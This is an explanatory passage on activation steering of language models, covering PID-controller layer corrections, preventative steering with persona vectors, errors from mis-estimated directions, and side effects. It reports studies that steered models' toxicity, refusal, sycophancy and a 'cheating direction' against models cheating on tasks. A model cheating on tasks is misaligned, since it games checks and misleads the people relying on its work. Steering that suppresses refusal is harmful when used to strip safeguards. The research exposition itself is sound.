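A correction at one layer can be too small because later layers add the trait back, or too large because corrections accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues adjust for this with a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Let r(k) be the gap at layer k between the average activation of the target group and that of the group being edited. The correction is

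u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

The proportional term responds to the current gap, the integral term to the total of the earlier gaps, and the derivative term to how fast the gap is changing.

Suppose the gap starts at 4 and each layer adds 1 to it. With Kp = 0.5 and no other terms, each correction halves the gap before the layer adds 1. The gap goes from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25 and approaches 2, so the proportional term alone never closes it.

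With the integral term added at Ki = 0.25, the gap goes from 4 to 3, 1.5, 0, −1.1 and −1.7 before it turns back towards zero. This is the overshoot that Nguyen and colleagues set out to reduce. When the gap first reaches zero, the earlier gaps total 8.5, so the controller still makes a correction of about 2.1, although 1 would be enough to keep it there.

The derivative term weakens the correction while the gap is closing quickly. For example, when the gap falls from 3 to 1.5, a Kd of 0.3 reduces the next correction by 0.45. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this term never makes the first overshoot larger. In their measurements on a Qwen model and an untrained 150-layer network, the term made the overshoot substantially smaller.

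The controller reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama-3-8B. The best existing method reached 0.7% and 1.2%, differences about as large as the variation between runs. MMLU scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. In suppressing refusal, the controller beat the plain difference in means by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points in five models.

However, the researchers calculate the corrections in advance, using the average gap over the training examples. The controller doesn't measure the gap for a new input, so it can't make a smaller correction when the input has little of the trait. The toxicity scores also can't show overshoot in behaviour, because they can't go below zero.

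### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the unwanted vector to a model during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose a model's component along a sycophancy vector v is 2, and fitting the training data requires 6. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to increase its component by 4. If the developer adds 4v during training, the model doesn't need to learn that increase. Its component is still 2 when the developer removes the vector, and it needs no edit after deployment.

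In the original persona-vector experiments, adding a trait's vector during training limited how much of that trait the models acquired and preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector after training.

The method can overshoot if the data contain less of the trait than the developer expected. If training fully adapts the model to the added vector,

final component = level the data call for − amount added

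If fitting benign data requires a component of 2 along v, adding 4v during training would leave the model at −2 once the vector is removed, because the model learns to cancel the vector and keeps doing so. This has the same effect as subtracting 4v, except that the developer can't undo it by switching off an edit. Real training may cancel only part of the vector, so the final component could be anywhere between 2 and −2.

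Benign data are therefore a good test for overshoot if researchers compare the final model with the model before any training. If they compare it only with a model trained without the vector, they could miss a fall below the starting level. Even with the right comparison, a scale that stops at zero, like the one Tang and colleagues used, could show that a model had become less sycophantic than it was originally, but not that it had become contrarian.

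### When the direction is wrong

All of these designs can stop an edit at the right point but along the wrong direction. Suppose the first number in an activation represents caution and the second represents attention to detail, but the estimated caution direction, v = (0.8, 0.6), mixes the two. An ordinary activation of (3, 1) has a component of 3 along v, so the developer caps it at 3.

A task that needs ordinary caution but close attention to detail might produce the activation (3, 6), with a component of 6 along v. The cap subtracts 3v, giving (0.6, 4.2). This brings the component to its limit but lowers true caution from its ordinary level of 3 to 0.6. A gate on the same direction would also respond to attention to detail as if it were caution. A controller would adjust the activation along the wrong direction, and preventative steering could train the model to cancel some of its attention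 to detail.

Meek and colleagues found that using their cheating direction to steer a model away from cheating also pushed it towards finishing the task, because reasoning in which the model declined to cheat usually came just before it submitted its work. Some of the increase in honest submissions may therefore have come from the model being more ready to submit.

The choice of direction also mattered in tests of cheating outside coding. Subtracting the original direction reduced cheating from 42% to 28%. A vector trained to make the model reject cheating reduced it to 12%, while degenerate answers rose from 4% to 6%.

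A direction found in one setting can also be wrong in another. Yoo and colleagues found that the English and Swahili versions of the assistant axis had a cosine of only 0.378. Moving an activation one unit along the English axis therefore moves it 0.378 units along the Swahili axis and 0.926 units perpendicular to that axis. The practical effect was smaller than one might expect from the low cosine. When the researchers steered towards harmful answers in nine languages, using each language's own axis instead of the English one increased those answers by only 2.1 percentage points on average.

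Steering often has unintended effects even when it changes the intended behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour also changed the other in between a third and a half of the tested pairs. Much of this came from a general shift between elaborate and terse answers. Capping a direction that includes this shift could shorten explanations whenever the cap takes effect.

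Testing for side effects in advance helps only with the abilities that researchers test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selected the strongest edits that kept losses on chosen benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Some of those edits still damaged abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover.
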